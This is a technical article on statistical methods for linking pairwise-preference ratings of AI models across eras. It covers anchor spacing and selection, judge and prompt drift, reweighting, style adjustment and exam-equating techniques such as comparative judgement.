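Short steps reduce the bias, but each one adds random error. The best step length depends on how much the analyst trusts the model.

Assume first that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. A gap of *D* logits is divided into *k* equal steps of *d* logits, so that *D* = *kd*, and *N* votes are shared equally among them. Write *g*(*d*) for *p*(1 − *p*) at a gap of *d*. Each step has *N*/*k* votes and therefore a variance of *k*/(*N* × *g*(*d*)). Adding up the *k* steps gives

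total variance = *k*² / (*N* × *g*(*d*)) = *D*² / (*N* × *d*² × *g*(*d*))

*D* and *N* are fixed, so the best step is the one that makes *d*² × *g*(*d*) as large as possible. For the logistic curve, *g*(*d*) = 1/(e^(*d*/2) + e^(−*d*/2))². Setting the derivative to zero leads to

(*d*/2) × tanh(*d*/2) = 1

The best step is *d* ≈ 2.40 logits (about 417 Elo points, or a 92% win rate). Any step between 300 and 550 points needs at most about 15% more votes than that.

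This result holds because longer steps mean fewer are needed to span the same gap, even though a vote at 417 points carries less than a third as much information as an even one. When links are nearly even, halving the length of the steps doubles their number and quadruples the total votes needed for the same precision.

The next table compares ways of measuring the 800-point gap. The second column assumes an exact model and 1,000 votes in total. The other columns assume that 4% of votes are coin tosses and that the analyst doesn't correct for them. "Total error" is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared chance error.

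| Design | Standard error, exact model | Average estimate, 4% careless | Total error, 1,000 votes | Total error, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55 | 607 | 196 | 193 |
| Two steps of 400 | 38 | 736 | 73 | 65 |
| Three steps of 267 | 43 | 755 | 61 | 47 |
| Four steps of 200 | 51 | 761 | 64 | 42 |
| Eight steps of 100 | 92 | 766 | 97 | 44 |

With an exact model, two steps are best. With a few careless votes, three steps are slightly better than four when there are 1,000 votes, but worse when there are 10,000. More votes reduce the chance error but not the bias, so they favour shorter steps. The direct comparison hardly improves with ten times as many votes.

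Steps of 200 to 300 points are a sensible target for most projects. They have little downside if the votes turn out clean, and they protect against both careless votes and a wrong curve.

Real anchors are rarely at the ideal points. Suppose the only available anchor is 600 points from one model and 200 from the other. If the rating model holds exactly, splitting 1,000 votes evenly between the two comparisons gives a standard error of 49 points, compared with 38 for a midway anchor. Giving about 71% of the votes to the comparison across the 600-point gap reduces the 49 points to 45.

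These calculations also assume that each anchor's strength stays constant. That is reasonable for steps within one era, where an extra anchor only requires more votes. A step between eras can also add drift, so it makes sense to use as few of those as the gap allows and to put any additional steps within the eras on either side.

### What happens when one model is the anchor for a whole leaderboard

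Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how a poorly placed anchor affects a ranking. They used 22 models' answers to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, which include 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 creative writing tasks. Five AI judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons.

For each judge, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairs to get a reference ranking. They then produced 22 more rankings, each based only on comparisons with one model. They measured how well each agreed with the reference using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

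With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the difference in τ between the best and worst anchors was 0.139. The 22 models form 231 pairs, so the worst anchor put 16 more pairs in the wrong order than the best one. τ formed an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's own rank, with the best anchors in the middle and the worst at the two ends.

The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst anchor with all five judges. Results for weak anchors varied more between judges. Llama 4 Maverick was the second-worst anchor with DeepSeek-V3 but better than average with two others.

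The o3 model did poorly as an anchor because it beat all 21 of its rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about which rival was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two models if they receive different verdicts against the anchor. The judges could give five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, so two models that both beat the anchor could still receive different verdicts. Only 45% of samples were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for o3-mini, the highest figure. Across the 22 anchors, this percentage accounted for 59% of the variation in τ.

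They also calculated how many prompts a one-sided test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of showing that one model is better than another. The calculation uses the share of informative prompts on which the better model gets the better verdict.

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts with the best anchor (61% informative) | Total prompts with o3 (45% informative) |
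|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are enough to detect all but the smallest of these differences. Even a test that also uses the size of each win would need 930 prompts to detect the smallest one with a typical anchor.

Agreement with human rankings depended on the anchor even more. The best and worst anchors differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in τ, depending on the judge. When all pairs were compared, replacing the worst of the five judges with the best changed τ by 0.18. This is good evidence that teams should choose the anchor as carefully as they usually choose the judge.

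A small pilot is enough to avoid the worst anchors. Estimates of how informative each anchor would be, based on 10 prompts and at least 8 models, had a correlation above 0.91 with those from the full dataset. For a link between eras, an equivalent pilot would collect a few dozen votes between each candidate anchor and the new models, then drop any anchor that almost always wins or loses.

### Why a link between eras fails differently

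Ranking new models is a different task from linking them to an old scale, so this experiment does not show that a much weaker anchor makes a link useless.

On a single-anchor leaderboard, comparisons with the anchor are the only evidence about which new model is better. Suppose two new models are 800 and 1,000 points ahead of the anchor. With 750 votes each against the anchor, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 130 points. With 750 votes directly between the two models, the standard error would be 15 points.

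In a link between eras, the new models usually have enough votes against one another to determine their order. The anchor is needed only to estimate how high the group as a whole should be rated. If 50 new models are each about 800 points ahead of an anchor, and each has 100 votes against it, the link has 5,000 votes and a standard error of only 25 points.

Bias is the greater danger here. If 4% of those 5,000 votes were careless, the estimate would put the new models about 193 points too close to the anchor, and the small standard error would not reflect this bias. The same bias would do less harm on a leaderboard, because it shrinks every model's lead without changing the order of the models.

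The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues could not have detected this bias, because it measured agreement between rankings, which stays perfect even if every gap is a third too small. Its prompts and judges were also the same throughout. The study shows convincingly that distant anchors waste votes and that medium-strength anchors are a good default, but it doesn't show how large an error distant anchors would cause in the measured distance between eras.

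### When the judge's preferences don't fit one scale

A large gap in quality between the anchor and the responses can also hide differences that matter. Suppose a weak anchor often gives wrong answers, and two new models are almost always right. Judges will prefer both models to the anchor because they are correct. When the judges compare the new models directly, they will base their choice on something else, such as clarity. One model could then win most of the direct comparisons even though both have identical records against the anchor.

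In more extreme cases, preferences form cycles. A judge may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its style, and C to A for its brevity. A different curve cannot fix this, because any model that gives each item one score and converts score differences into win rates with a rising curve has the same constraint. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on language models' own preferences, including choices in moral dilemmas. Every combination of model and dataset violated it by more than sampling noise could explain, even after controls for the order and labels of the options.

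Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for circular preferences in judgments of response quality, using 20 models and the AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were inconsistent, for four sets of three models.

| Models in the set | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Strongest far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
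| Top two close, weakest far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With the better judge, circular preferences were most common among similar models. Some inconsistency is expected when answers are nearly equal, so circular preferences alone are not a reason to prefer long steps or short ones. Order effects caused part of this inconsistency, but some cycles remained on prompts where swapping the answers never changed a verdict.

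Averaging over all the prompts removed most of the inconsistency. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no three models that beat one another in a circle, but the chain rule still failed slightly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. By the chain rule, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points.

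Errors of that size can reorder a leaderboard of similar models. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. An error of 33 points is modest compared with a gap of 800 points between eras, but a chain with one anchor at each step does nothing to reduce it. Using several anchors at each step helps, because four independent errors of 33 points average out to about 17.

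The analyst could also abandon the single scale. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that when votes contain many short cycles, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them can give unstable or distorted rankings. But some alternatives rank items directly from their observed results and, as Fang and colleagues note, don't use indirect comparisons. Those methods can't link two eras that are connected only by indirect comparisons. A better compromise is to keep a single scale but fit it separately for each kind of prompt, because one dimension of quality is more likely to dominate within each kind.

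### How two benchmarks replaced their baselines

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have both had to replace their baselines as models improved.

AlpacaEval's first baseline was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. GPT-4's win rate of 95.3% put it 523 points ahead of that baseline, well beyond the range where votes are efficient. On 3 January 2024, version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline to make the benchmark harder and to reflect the state of the art at the time.

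Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their experiment on AlpacaEval with 11 models, and the results suggest that neither AlpacaEval baseline was ideal for this later group. The worst anchor, Falcon 40B, had a τ of 0.60, while the best two reached 0.96. Falcon had won 45.7% of its comparisons with the original baseline, text-davinci-003, on an early AlpacaEval leaderboard, so that baseline was only about 30 Elo points stronger than Falcon. The second-worst anchor, with a τ of 0.78, was a preview of GPT-4 Turbo that is probably the same model as the new baseline.

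Arena-Hard has followed a similar path. Arena launched it in 2024 with 500 prompts and GPT-4-0314 as a strong baseline. Scores at launch ranged from 23% to 78%, so the best model was 220 Elo points ahead of the baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* records results for later models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ten best average between 0.67 and 0.79.

In version 2.0, the baseline is much closer to the models of 2025. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* puts o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a baseline gets against itself, with DeepSeek R1 at 57.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 54.2. o3-mini was a good choice for its time, since it was also the most informative anchor in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. But some models now far outscore it too. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* lists a top score of 0.862, which would be a lead of about 318 rating points, and an average of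 0.661 across 16 models.

Changing the baseline lets the benchmark distinguish current models again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. A model that wins 50% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than one that wins 50% of the time against text-davinci-003. AlpacaEval's later length correction includes a regression that can predict a model's win rate against other baselines. These predictions depend on the regression's curve, so they are least reliable when the baseline is much weaker or stronger than the model.

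A benchmark can avoid the break by testing a few models of intermediate strength against both baselines before it retires the old one. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was probably more than 523 points ahead of text-davinci-003, while the original ChatGPT was 317 points ahead. Scoring ChatGPT against both baselines would have split one very large gap into two moderate ones, provided the same judge scored both sets of comparisons.

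## When prompts, judges or standards change between eras

A stored answer from 2023 may win a different share of votes in 2029, even though its text hasn't changed. Users may start to ask harder questions, on which old models do especially badly. They may also come to prefer short answers to long ones, or know more than they used to. In *How much item drift is too much?*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2013) imagine an exam with the same question about HIV in 1986 and in 1992. The question would have tested obscure immunology in 1986, but by 1992 the topic was in the news, so a correct answer would have meant something quite different.

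### How drift changes the estimated shift

For each anchor *a*, let *D*ₐ be its old score minus its new score. If only the scale differed between eras, every *D*ₐ would equal the true shift *c*, apart from chance error. Drift adds another term:

*D*ₐ = *c* + *δ*ₐ + chance error

Here *δ*ₐ is positive if the new prompts or judges cost the anchor votes against the new models, and negative if they help it. Averaging over the anchors gives

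estimated shift = true shift + average drift + average chance error

More votes reduce only the last term. If the average drift is positive, the new models will look too strong on the old scale.

Suppose four anchors give shifts of 1.30, 1.25, 1.35 and 0.70 logits. Their mean is 1.15 and their median is 1.275. If each shift has a standard error of 0.14, the gap between the fourth and the average of the other three is 3.7 times the standard error of that gap, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Leaving out the fourth anchor would give a mean shift of 1.30 and raise every new model by 26 Elo points compared with using the mean of all four.

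### Drift that all the anchors share

Now suppose the new judges dislike something that all four anchors have in common, such as long introductions, and each anchor loses a further 0.40 logits against the new models. The four shifts become 1.70, 1.65, 1.75 and 1.10. The anchors agree with one another as closely as before, but the estimated shift has risen by 69 Elo points. The votes would look the same if the new models were really 0.40 logits better, so it is impossible to tell from the anchors' votes which explanation is correct.

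Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show why the same is true of exams. Raising one group's ability and making every question harder for that group by the same amount leaves the chance of each answer unchanged. In their example, three of five questions are equally hard for equally able people in two groups, while the fourth and fifth are easier for the first group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. Using the fifth question as the anchor fits the answers exactly as well as using a fair one, but it overrates the first group by 0.8 logits and makes the three fair questions look 0.8 logits too hard for that group.

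The votes therefore determine only the differences between the anchors' drifts. In the original four-anchor example, the fourth anchor fared about 0.60 logits better than the others, but this could mean that it gained or that they lost. Using the mean assumes that the drifts average zero, while using the median assumes that the middle drift is zero, which is reasonable if most anchors are stable. But if the first three anchors come from one developer and lost votes together, the true shift is 0.70, and the median is wrong by 100 Elo points.

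### How exam boards look for drifting questions

Exam boards often fix the difficulties of shared questions, called *anchors*, at their old values. An anchor's *displacement* is the difference between its fixed value and the value estimated from the new data alone. O'Neill and colleagues report that two US medical boards treat a displacement of 0.6 logits or more as excessive. At the American Board of Family Medicine, this rule typically flags 10% to 25% of the anchors. Boards usually stop using a flagged question as an anchor and estimate its difficulty afresh.

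That threshold equals 104 Elo points, which is too high for a link with few anchors. If one of four anchors drifts by 0.59 logits, it stays under the threshold and moves the mean shift by 26 points.

Displacement can also make stable questions look as if they have drifted. Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, point out that the widely used program Winsteps centres its new estimates on zero, which forces the displacements to add up to zero. If some questions become easier, the stable ones will therefore seem to have become harder. In their simulations, this happened whenever the drift was mainly in one direction, but not when equal numbers of questions drifted each way. Testing more candidates did not help.

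The *robust z* statistic reduces this problem by using the median and the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values), which a few outliers barely affect:

*z*ₐ = (*D*ₐ − median) / (0.74 × IQR)

The usual rule flags an anchor if its *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The next table shows the results of both methods for the four anchors.

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 |
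|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score minus new | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| Distance from the median | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.075 | −0.575 |
| Robust *z* | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −3.9 |

The fourth anchor pulls the mean towards itself, so its distance from the mean is only 0.45 and it would pass the 0.6 threshold. Its robust *z* of −3.9 flags it clearly, but with so few anchors the IQR depends on how the software defines quartiles, and another common definition gives −2.2.

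In *Finding Stability*, Steedle (2022) compared five ways of detecting drift on real data from the ACT, a US college admissions test. He took a test form that candidates had sat on two occasions and linked it to itself, so a correct link would convert every score to the same score. He repeated this 100 times with a random quarter of the questions as anchors. Of the 19 anchors in the English test, robust *z* removed 2.9 on average, and a significance test removed 7.3. The two methods that removed the fewest anchors, averaging 0.4 and 0.6, also had the lowest error.

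The significance test did worst because each sample had more than 2,000 candidates, enough to make trivial differences significant. Anchors with thousands of votes would cause the same problem. It is better to flag an anchor only if its drift is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, for example if removing the anchor would move the link by more than 20 Elo points.

### Robust links, and the case against dropping anchors

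An analyst can also reduce the influence of outliers without removing any anchor outright. Engels, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning*, tested several such methods. One of them replaces the squared error of each anchor with approximately

*x*² / (*x*² + 0.01)

where *x* is the distance between the anchor's own shift and the common one. An anchor 0.1 logits away adds 0.5 to the total, and a very distant anchor adds almost 1, however far away it is. Minimising the sum for the four anchors gives a shift of 1.30, as if the fourth were absent.

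In one simulation study, a few questions drifted and the rest were stable. When the drifts did not cancel out, joint fits and fixed anchors recovered the trend least accurately. A method that estimates each question's drift but shrinks small estimates towards zero did best, followed by robust linking. These results qualify the evidence for joint fits and are another reason to start with separate fits.

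Whether to drop or down-weight an anchor depends on why it drifted. Engels and colleagues treat drift as a bias to remove, but removing questions that don't fit a model can change what the test measures. Two of the same researchers, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), had earlier argued against dropping questions just because they don't fit. They point out that researchers would not remove pupils who answer in unusual ways, because the sample would no longer represent the population. They think the same should apply to questions if the test is meant to represent a whole subject.

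The same can happen with preference data. Suppose the fourth anchor is the only one that is good at coding, and users now ask far more coding questions. Its gain then reflects a real change in what people want from a model. Dropping that anchor would make the others look consistent but leave coding out of the link.

Exam research offers no general rule for when to drop a shared question. Clauser notes that using every shared question gives the most accurate link in principle, and that methods for detecting drift provide no objective criterion for leaving one out. By contrast, Winsteps' *Anchored estimation* recommends starting with about ten shared questions as anchors because some will probably malfunction, and says that the nine left after dropping a bad one are better than the original ten.

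I would be stricter with three or four anchors than with ten.

With so few anchors, each one makes up a large part of the evidence, so it is worth finding out why an anchor drifted before removing it. An unannounced update to the model is a good reason to drop the anchor, while a change in what users ask or prefer is a reason to keep it and model the change. If the cause remains unknown, the analyst can report both results, which here are shifts of 1.15 and 1.30.

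### Reweighting both eras to one mix of prompts

If the mix of prompts changed, the analyst can reweight the votes so that both eras have the same mix. Suppose 20% of prompts were hard in 2023 and 60% in 2026, and old model A and new model B were each compared with anchor model C.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All votes in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C (2023) | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| B beats C (2026) | 65% | 90% | 80% |

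Linking the totals through C puts B 192 Elo points ahead of A. This figure combines A's record on mostly easy prompts with B's record on mostly hard ones, so it describes neither year. To fix this, give each vote the weight

weight = category's share in the target mix / category's share in that era's votes

To match the 2023 mix, each easy vote from 2026 gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each hard vote a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. B's win rate against C then falls to 70%, and its lead over A falls to 98 points. Reweighting the 2023 votes to the 2026 mix gives a lead of 234 points. Both leads are correct but suit different uses, so anyone reporting a link should state the target mix.

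Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With these weights, 1,000 votes from 2026 carry about as much information as 600 unweighted ones. The method also assumes that the categories capture what changed. If "hard" prompts in 2026 are harder than "hard" prompts in 2023, some drift will remain. One classifier should therefore label both eras' prompts by the same criteria. A category with no votes in one era, such as a kind of task that no 2023 model could attempt, cannot be reweighted.

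### Having today's judges vote on old pairs

To check for a change in judges, researchers can have judges in 2026 vote on the same pairs that people judged in 2023, if someone kept the old responses. The prompts and responses are identical, so any change in the win rate beyond chance must come from the judges or the way they voted.

| | 2023 prompts | 2026 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 judges | Original votes | No longer possible |
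| 2026 judges | New votes on old pairs | New votes on new pairs |

Comparing the two cells in the first column measures the change in judges, and comparing the two cells in the bottom row measures the change in prompts. The second comparison is possible only for models that can still answer new prompts.

In the running example, A won 60% of its 2023 votes against C, and the link put B 231 points ahead of A. Suppose 2026 judges look at 400 of the old pairs and prefer A in 52%. A's lead over C would then fall from 70 Elo points to 14. If the original rate also came from 400 votes, the 56-point change has a standard error of about 25, so it is probably real. B would be about 287 points ahead of A by the 2026 judges' standards.

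This assumes that the interface and instructions have stayed the same. Judges in 2026 also have hindsight and may mark down an answer that was correct when the model wrote it. That is another reason to leave out dated prompts, unless the link should also measure current accuracy.

New votes on old pairs can also fail to reveal a change in taste that affects all the old models equally. If the old models all wrote long answers and judges now prefer short ones, both answers in every old pair become less appealing by the same amount, so the win rates stay the same. The change shows up only when judges compare old answers with new ones.

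### How much do judges change?

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence of how AI judges change between versions. It compares the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave the same machine learning research proposals. It distinguishes three kinds of change, which would affect pairwise votes differently.

| Change in the judge | Effect on scores | Effect on pairwise votes |
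|---|---|---|
| Origin | All scores rise or fall | None, because both responses move together |
| Resolution | Scores bunch together | More ties and near-random votes, so gaps shrink |
| Order | Some responses overtake others | Different winners |

Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, so newer versions were not consistently harsher. Mistral-Small 3.2's scores almost no longer distinguished between proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. The ranking of the proposals also changed more between versions than when one version scored them twice.

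Changes in how responses rank are the most serious problem for a link, because shifting and rescaling the scores cannot undo them. For Qwen and Gemma, the best linear conversion of old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Part of that variation is random, but a conversion that is right on average can clearly be wrong for individual responses.

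A judge's quality also depends on the prompts. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges from two model families, plus two reference judges, on four datasets, and no judge was best on all four. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both between the same two small Qwen3 models. They also found that asking one judge repeatedly adds little, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46.3% to only 48.2%. A budget for judging old pairs is therefore better spent on more pairs than on repeated verdicts.

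Keeping the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem either. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a fixed judge can come to agree less with people because the cases it sees have changed.

AI judges can also change in the middle of an era. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' scores for the same items over a month, and attributes most of the increase in Mistral's drift to a single change in its system. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to catch such changes:

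1. Before the era begins, set aside some responses with human scores.
2. At regular intervals, have the current judge score one of them again.
3. Track the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones, and raise an alarm if it moves from its starting value.

New models never enter this set, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. In Li's experiments, the method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. A standard significance test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Checking repeatedly requires a test designed for continuous monitoring, such as the one Li uses.

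There is less evidence about people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained a model on each participant's answers from one session, tested it on later sessions, and found that the models' errors increased over time for some participants in three of four settings. Tastes in chatbot answers may change at a different rate from moral views, so collecting new votes on old pairs is still the best way to measure the change in a particular dataset.

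### Adjusting for style

Adding *covariates*, measured features of the responses, to the Bradley-Terry model can correct for some of the drift that old pairs miss. The log-odds that response *i* beats response *j* in era *e* become

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + Σₖ *β*ₖ,ₑ × *x*ₖ

where *x*ₖ is the difference between the responses on feature *k*, and *β*ₖ,ₑ is how much judges in that era care about it. The scores *s* then compare models as if their answers had the same style.

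Arena's style control works in this way within a single period. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains that it adjusts for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum, then normalises the result. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

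Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

A link between eras needs a separate coefficient for each era on features such as length. Suppose an extra unit of length added 0.25 logits to a model's score in 2023 but subtracts 0.10 in 2026, and all the anchors are one unit longer than the new models. The change in taste then lowers every anchor by 0.35 logits, or 61 Elo points, relative to the new models. Comparisons among the anchors can't reveal this because it affects them all equally. But the 2026 models differ in length, so votes between them show how much judges now care about it, and votes between the 2023 models show how much judges cared then.

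If the new models would lead the anchors by 1.00 logit at equal response length, their lead is 0.75 logits (130 Elo points) under 2023 tastes and 1.10 logits (191 points) under 2026 tastes. The analyst can report the lead for whichever year's tastes the link is meant to reflect.

This correction assumes that length has the same effect in comparisons between new and old models as in comparisons among new ones, and that the analyst has measured the features that matter. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. Longer answers may also be better, for instance because they show the reasoning behind a result, in which case controlling for length could remove part of a real difference in quality.

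### Does the link hold in every subgroup?

One requirement for equating is *population invariance*, which means that every subgroup gives the same result. *Population Invariance of Score Linking* (Dorans, 2003) collects studies of this requirement on US Advanced Placement exams. For preference data, the subgroups can be kinds of prompt or kinds of judge.

To check it, estimate the shift *c*₉ separately in each subgroup *g*, and compare it with the overall shift *c*. If *w*₉ is the subgroup's share of the target mix, a simple summary is the root mean square difference:

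RMSD = √( Σ *w*₉ × (*c*₉ − *c*)² )

| Prompts | Share | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 1.50 |
| Writing | 30% | 1.10 |
| Other | 40% | 1.30 |

The overall shift is 1.30 and the RMSD is 0.155 logits, or 27 Elo points. If each subgroup's shift has an independent standard error of 0.10, chance alone would produce an RMSD of about 0.08. Subtracting the square of this from the square of the observed RMSD and taking the square root leaves about 0.13 logits, or 23 points. If the true shifts were equal, differences this large would arise only about 2% of the time.

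If the link includes a slope, the subgroups' links may agree near the anchors but differ higher up the scale, so the analyst should use each subgroup's link to convert the scores of the models of interest and compare the results.

In Zhang and Yang's results for Gemma, an average hid a failure of invariance. Across the main pool of proposals, the new version was stricter than the old by only 0.11 standard deviations, which could have been chance. But it was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Responses from old and new models also differ in quality, so it is useful to divide them by quality.

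A voting site can check whether judges' experience affects the link by computing it once from frequent voters and once from first-time visitors. If the two results differ, a change in the proportion of frequent voters between eras will look like a change in the models, and the votes need reweighting by type of voter as well as by type of prompt. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) lists a similar study in testing, of whether including people who had taken the US medical school admissions test before affected its equating.

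## Making a link when the datasets share no model

When two eras have no anchor, any distance between them fits the votes equally well, so the distance has to come from new data or an assumption.

New data is usually the better source, and a group that has lost access to the old models may still be able to collect it if it has their answers. If only the votes survive, the analyst has to use other records of the models, such as benchmark scores, or make assumptions about them.

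### How exam boards compare work from different years

England's exam boards write new questions every year and keep them secret until the exam, so papers from two different years usually have no questions or candidates in common. *Maintaining performance standards* (Bramley and Black, 2008) notes that linking such papers statistically would take an extra assumption, for example that both years' candidates were equally able. Making the same assumption about AI models would mean treating every generation as equal to the one before.

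The boards do have the candidates' scripts, which examiners have already marked. In 2005 Tom Bramley proposed a way to use them:

1. Choose scripts from both years that cover most of the range of marks, typically about 50 from each, and remove the marks.
2. Sort them into packs of up to ten, half from each year, with each script in several packs.
3. Ask subject experts to rank each pack by quality, allowing for any difference in difficulty between the two papers.
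4. Turn the rankings into pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every script a quality score on one scale.
5. For each year, fit a line that relates marks to quality scores. Marks that correspond to the same quality score are equivalent.

If a quality score of 1 corresponds to 25 marks on last year's exam and 28 on this year's, this year's exam is 3 marks easier at that level.

Judges only compare scripts with one another, so it doesn't matter if one judge is harsher than another. They also never see the marks, so a weak correlation between marks and quality scores would mean that judges and markers valued different things. Bramley and Black report correlations of around 0.8 to 0.9.

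### Using each script only once

The Bradley-Terry fit needs many comparisons of each script, which takes up a lot of the experts' time. But the boards already have a mark for every script and need only the difference in difficulty between the papers. Tom Benton's method, *simplified pairs*, therefore leaves out the Bradley-Terry fit. Each pair has one script from each paper, and ideally each script appears in only one pair. A logistic regression then relates the judges' choices to *d*, the second script's mark minus the first's:

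P(judge prefers the second script) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*d*))

The two scripts are equally likely to win when *d* = −β₀/β₁, which is the estimated difference in difficulty. *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating* (Benton, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which five judges compared 289 pairs of Sociology scripts marked out of 75. The estimate was −2.6, meaning that a script on the second paper needed 2.6 fewer marks to look as good as one on the first, so the second paper was harder.

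*Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) tests both designs on simulated exams that differ in difficulty by 4 marks out of 100. Simplified pairs was about as precise with 300 comparisons as the older design was with 1,500. Every script seems a little better or worse than its mark suggests. Using more scripts averages out these discrepancies, but judging the same 50 again does not.

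The simulations also revealed a bias in the usual version of Bramley's method, which predicts marks from quality scores. Boards choose scripts with the same spread of marks from each year, so if the quality scores were pure noise, both regression lines would be flat at the same average mark. The method would then show no difference between the papers, however large the true difference was. Reliable quality scores make the bias small but don't eliminate it.

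### How accurate are the judges?

Benton and colleagues tested simplified pairs against a known answer, using two English Literature essay questions. Statistical equating, based on 145 pupils who had answered both questions, indicated that the second was harder by 9.3% of the maximum mark. Six experienced markers, who did not know this result, each compared 50 pairs of essays. Their choices implied a difference of 11.9%, with a 95% interval from 6.8% to 17.0%.

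The exam board OCR has since tried such methods on a larger scale. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports 13 pilots covering 36 grade boundaries. The differences between the judges' boundaries and the actual ones ranged from −8% to +8% of the maximum mark and averaged −1%. The pilots could estimate the overall difference in difficulty between two papers to within about 4%. The simplified designs usually took about 30 hours of judges' time in total, and the older ones took between 46 and 140.

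OCR also used simplified pairs to help set boundaries on seven live papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had made the usual statistical evidence unavailable. However, agreement with actual boundaries is only moderately good evidence of accuracy. The boards had set those boundaries mainly with a method that keeps national grades stable from year to year, so the boundaries could be wrong too. A margin of 4% is also as large as the average change in OCR's GCSE boundaries between 2015 and 2016.

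*Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), a study from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, provides a stricter test. It covers 17 judging exercises with scripts from the National Reference Test. Versions of this annual test share questions, so statistical methods can equate them precisely. The judges' results differed from the statistical ones by less than 1 mark out of 25 on average in English, and by about 1 to 2 marks out of 50 in maths. Repeating an exercise with different judges and a new selection of scripts changed the result by only about 1 mark.

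Assuming that every pair of tests was equally hard would have given errors about as small as these, because the judges had only small differences to detect. The two English tests were equally hard, and the maths tests differed by at most about 2 marks.

The study also looked for bias at the maths grade boundaries where the two tests differed by more than 1.5 marks, and found it in most cases. Judges tended to give too little credit for work on the harder test. When the second test was easier, they judged it slightly harder on average. When the second test was harder, simplified pairs showed no clear bias, but the older paired design did. Repeating the exercise would not expose this kind of error, because a new panel is likely to make the same mistake.

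Experts can therefore compare work from different years, but they struggle to account for how difficult the questions were. Researchers comparing AI models can often avoid this problem.

### Comparing new answers with stored ones

If someone kept the old prompts and answers, the new models can answer the old prompts. Judges can then compare an old and a new answer to the same prompt, without having to allow for differences in prompt difficulty.

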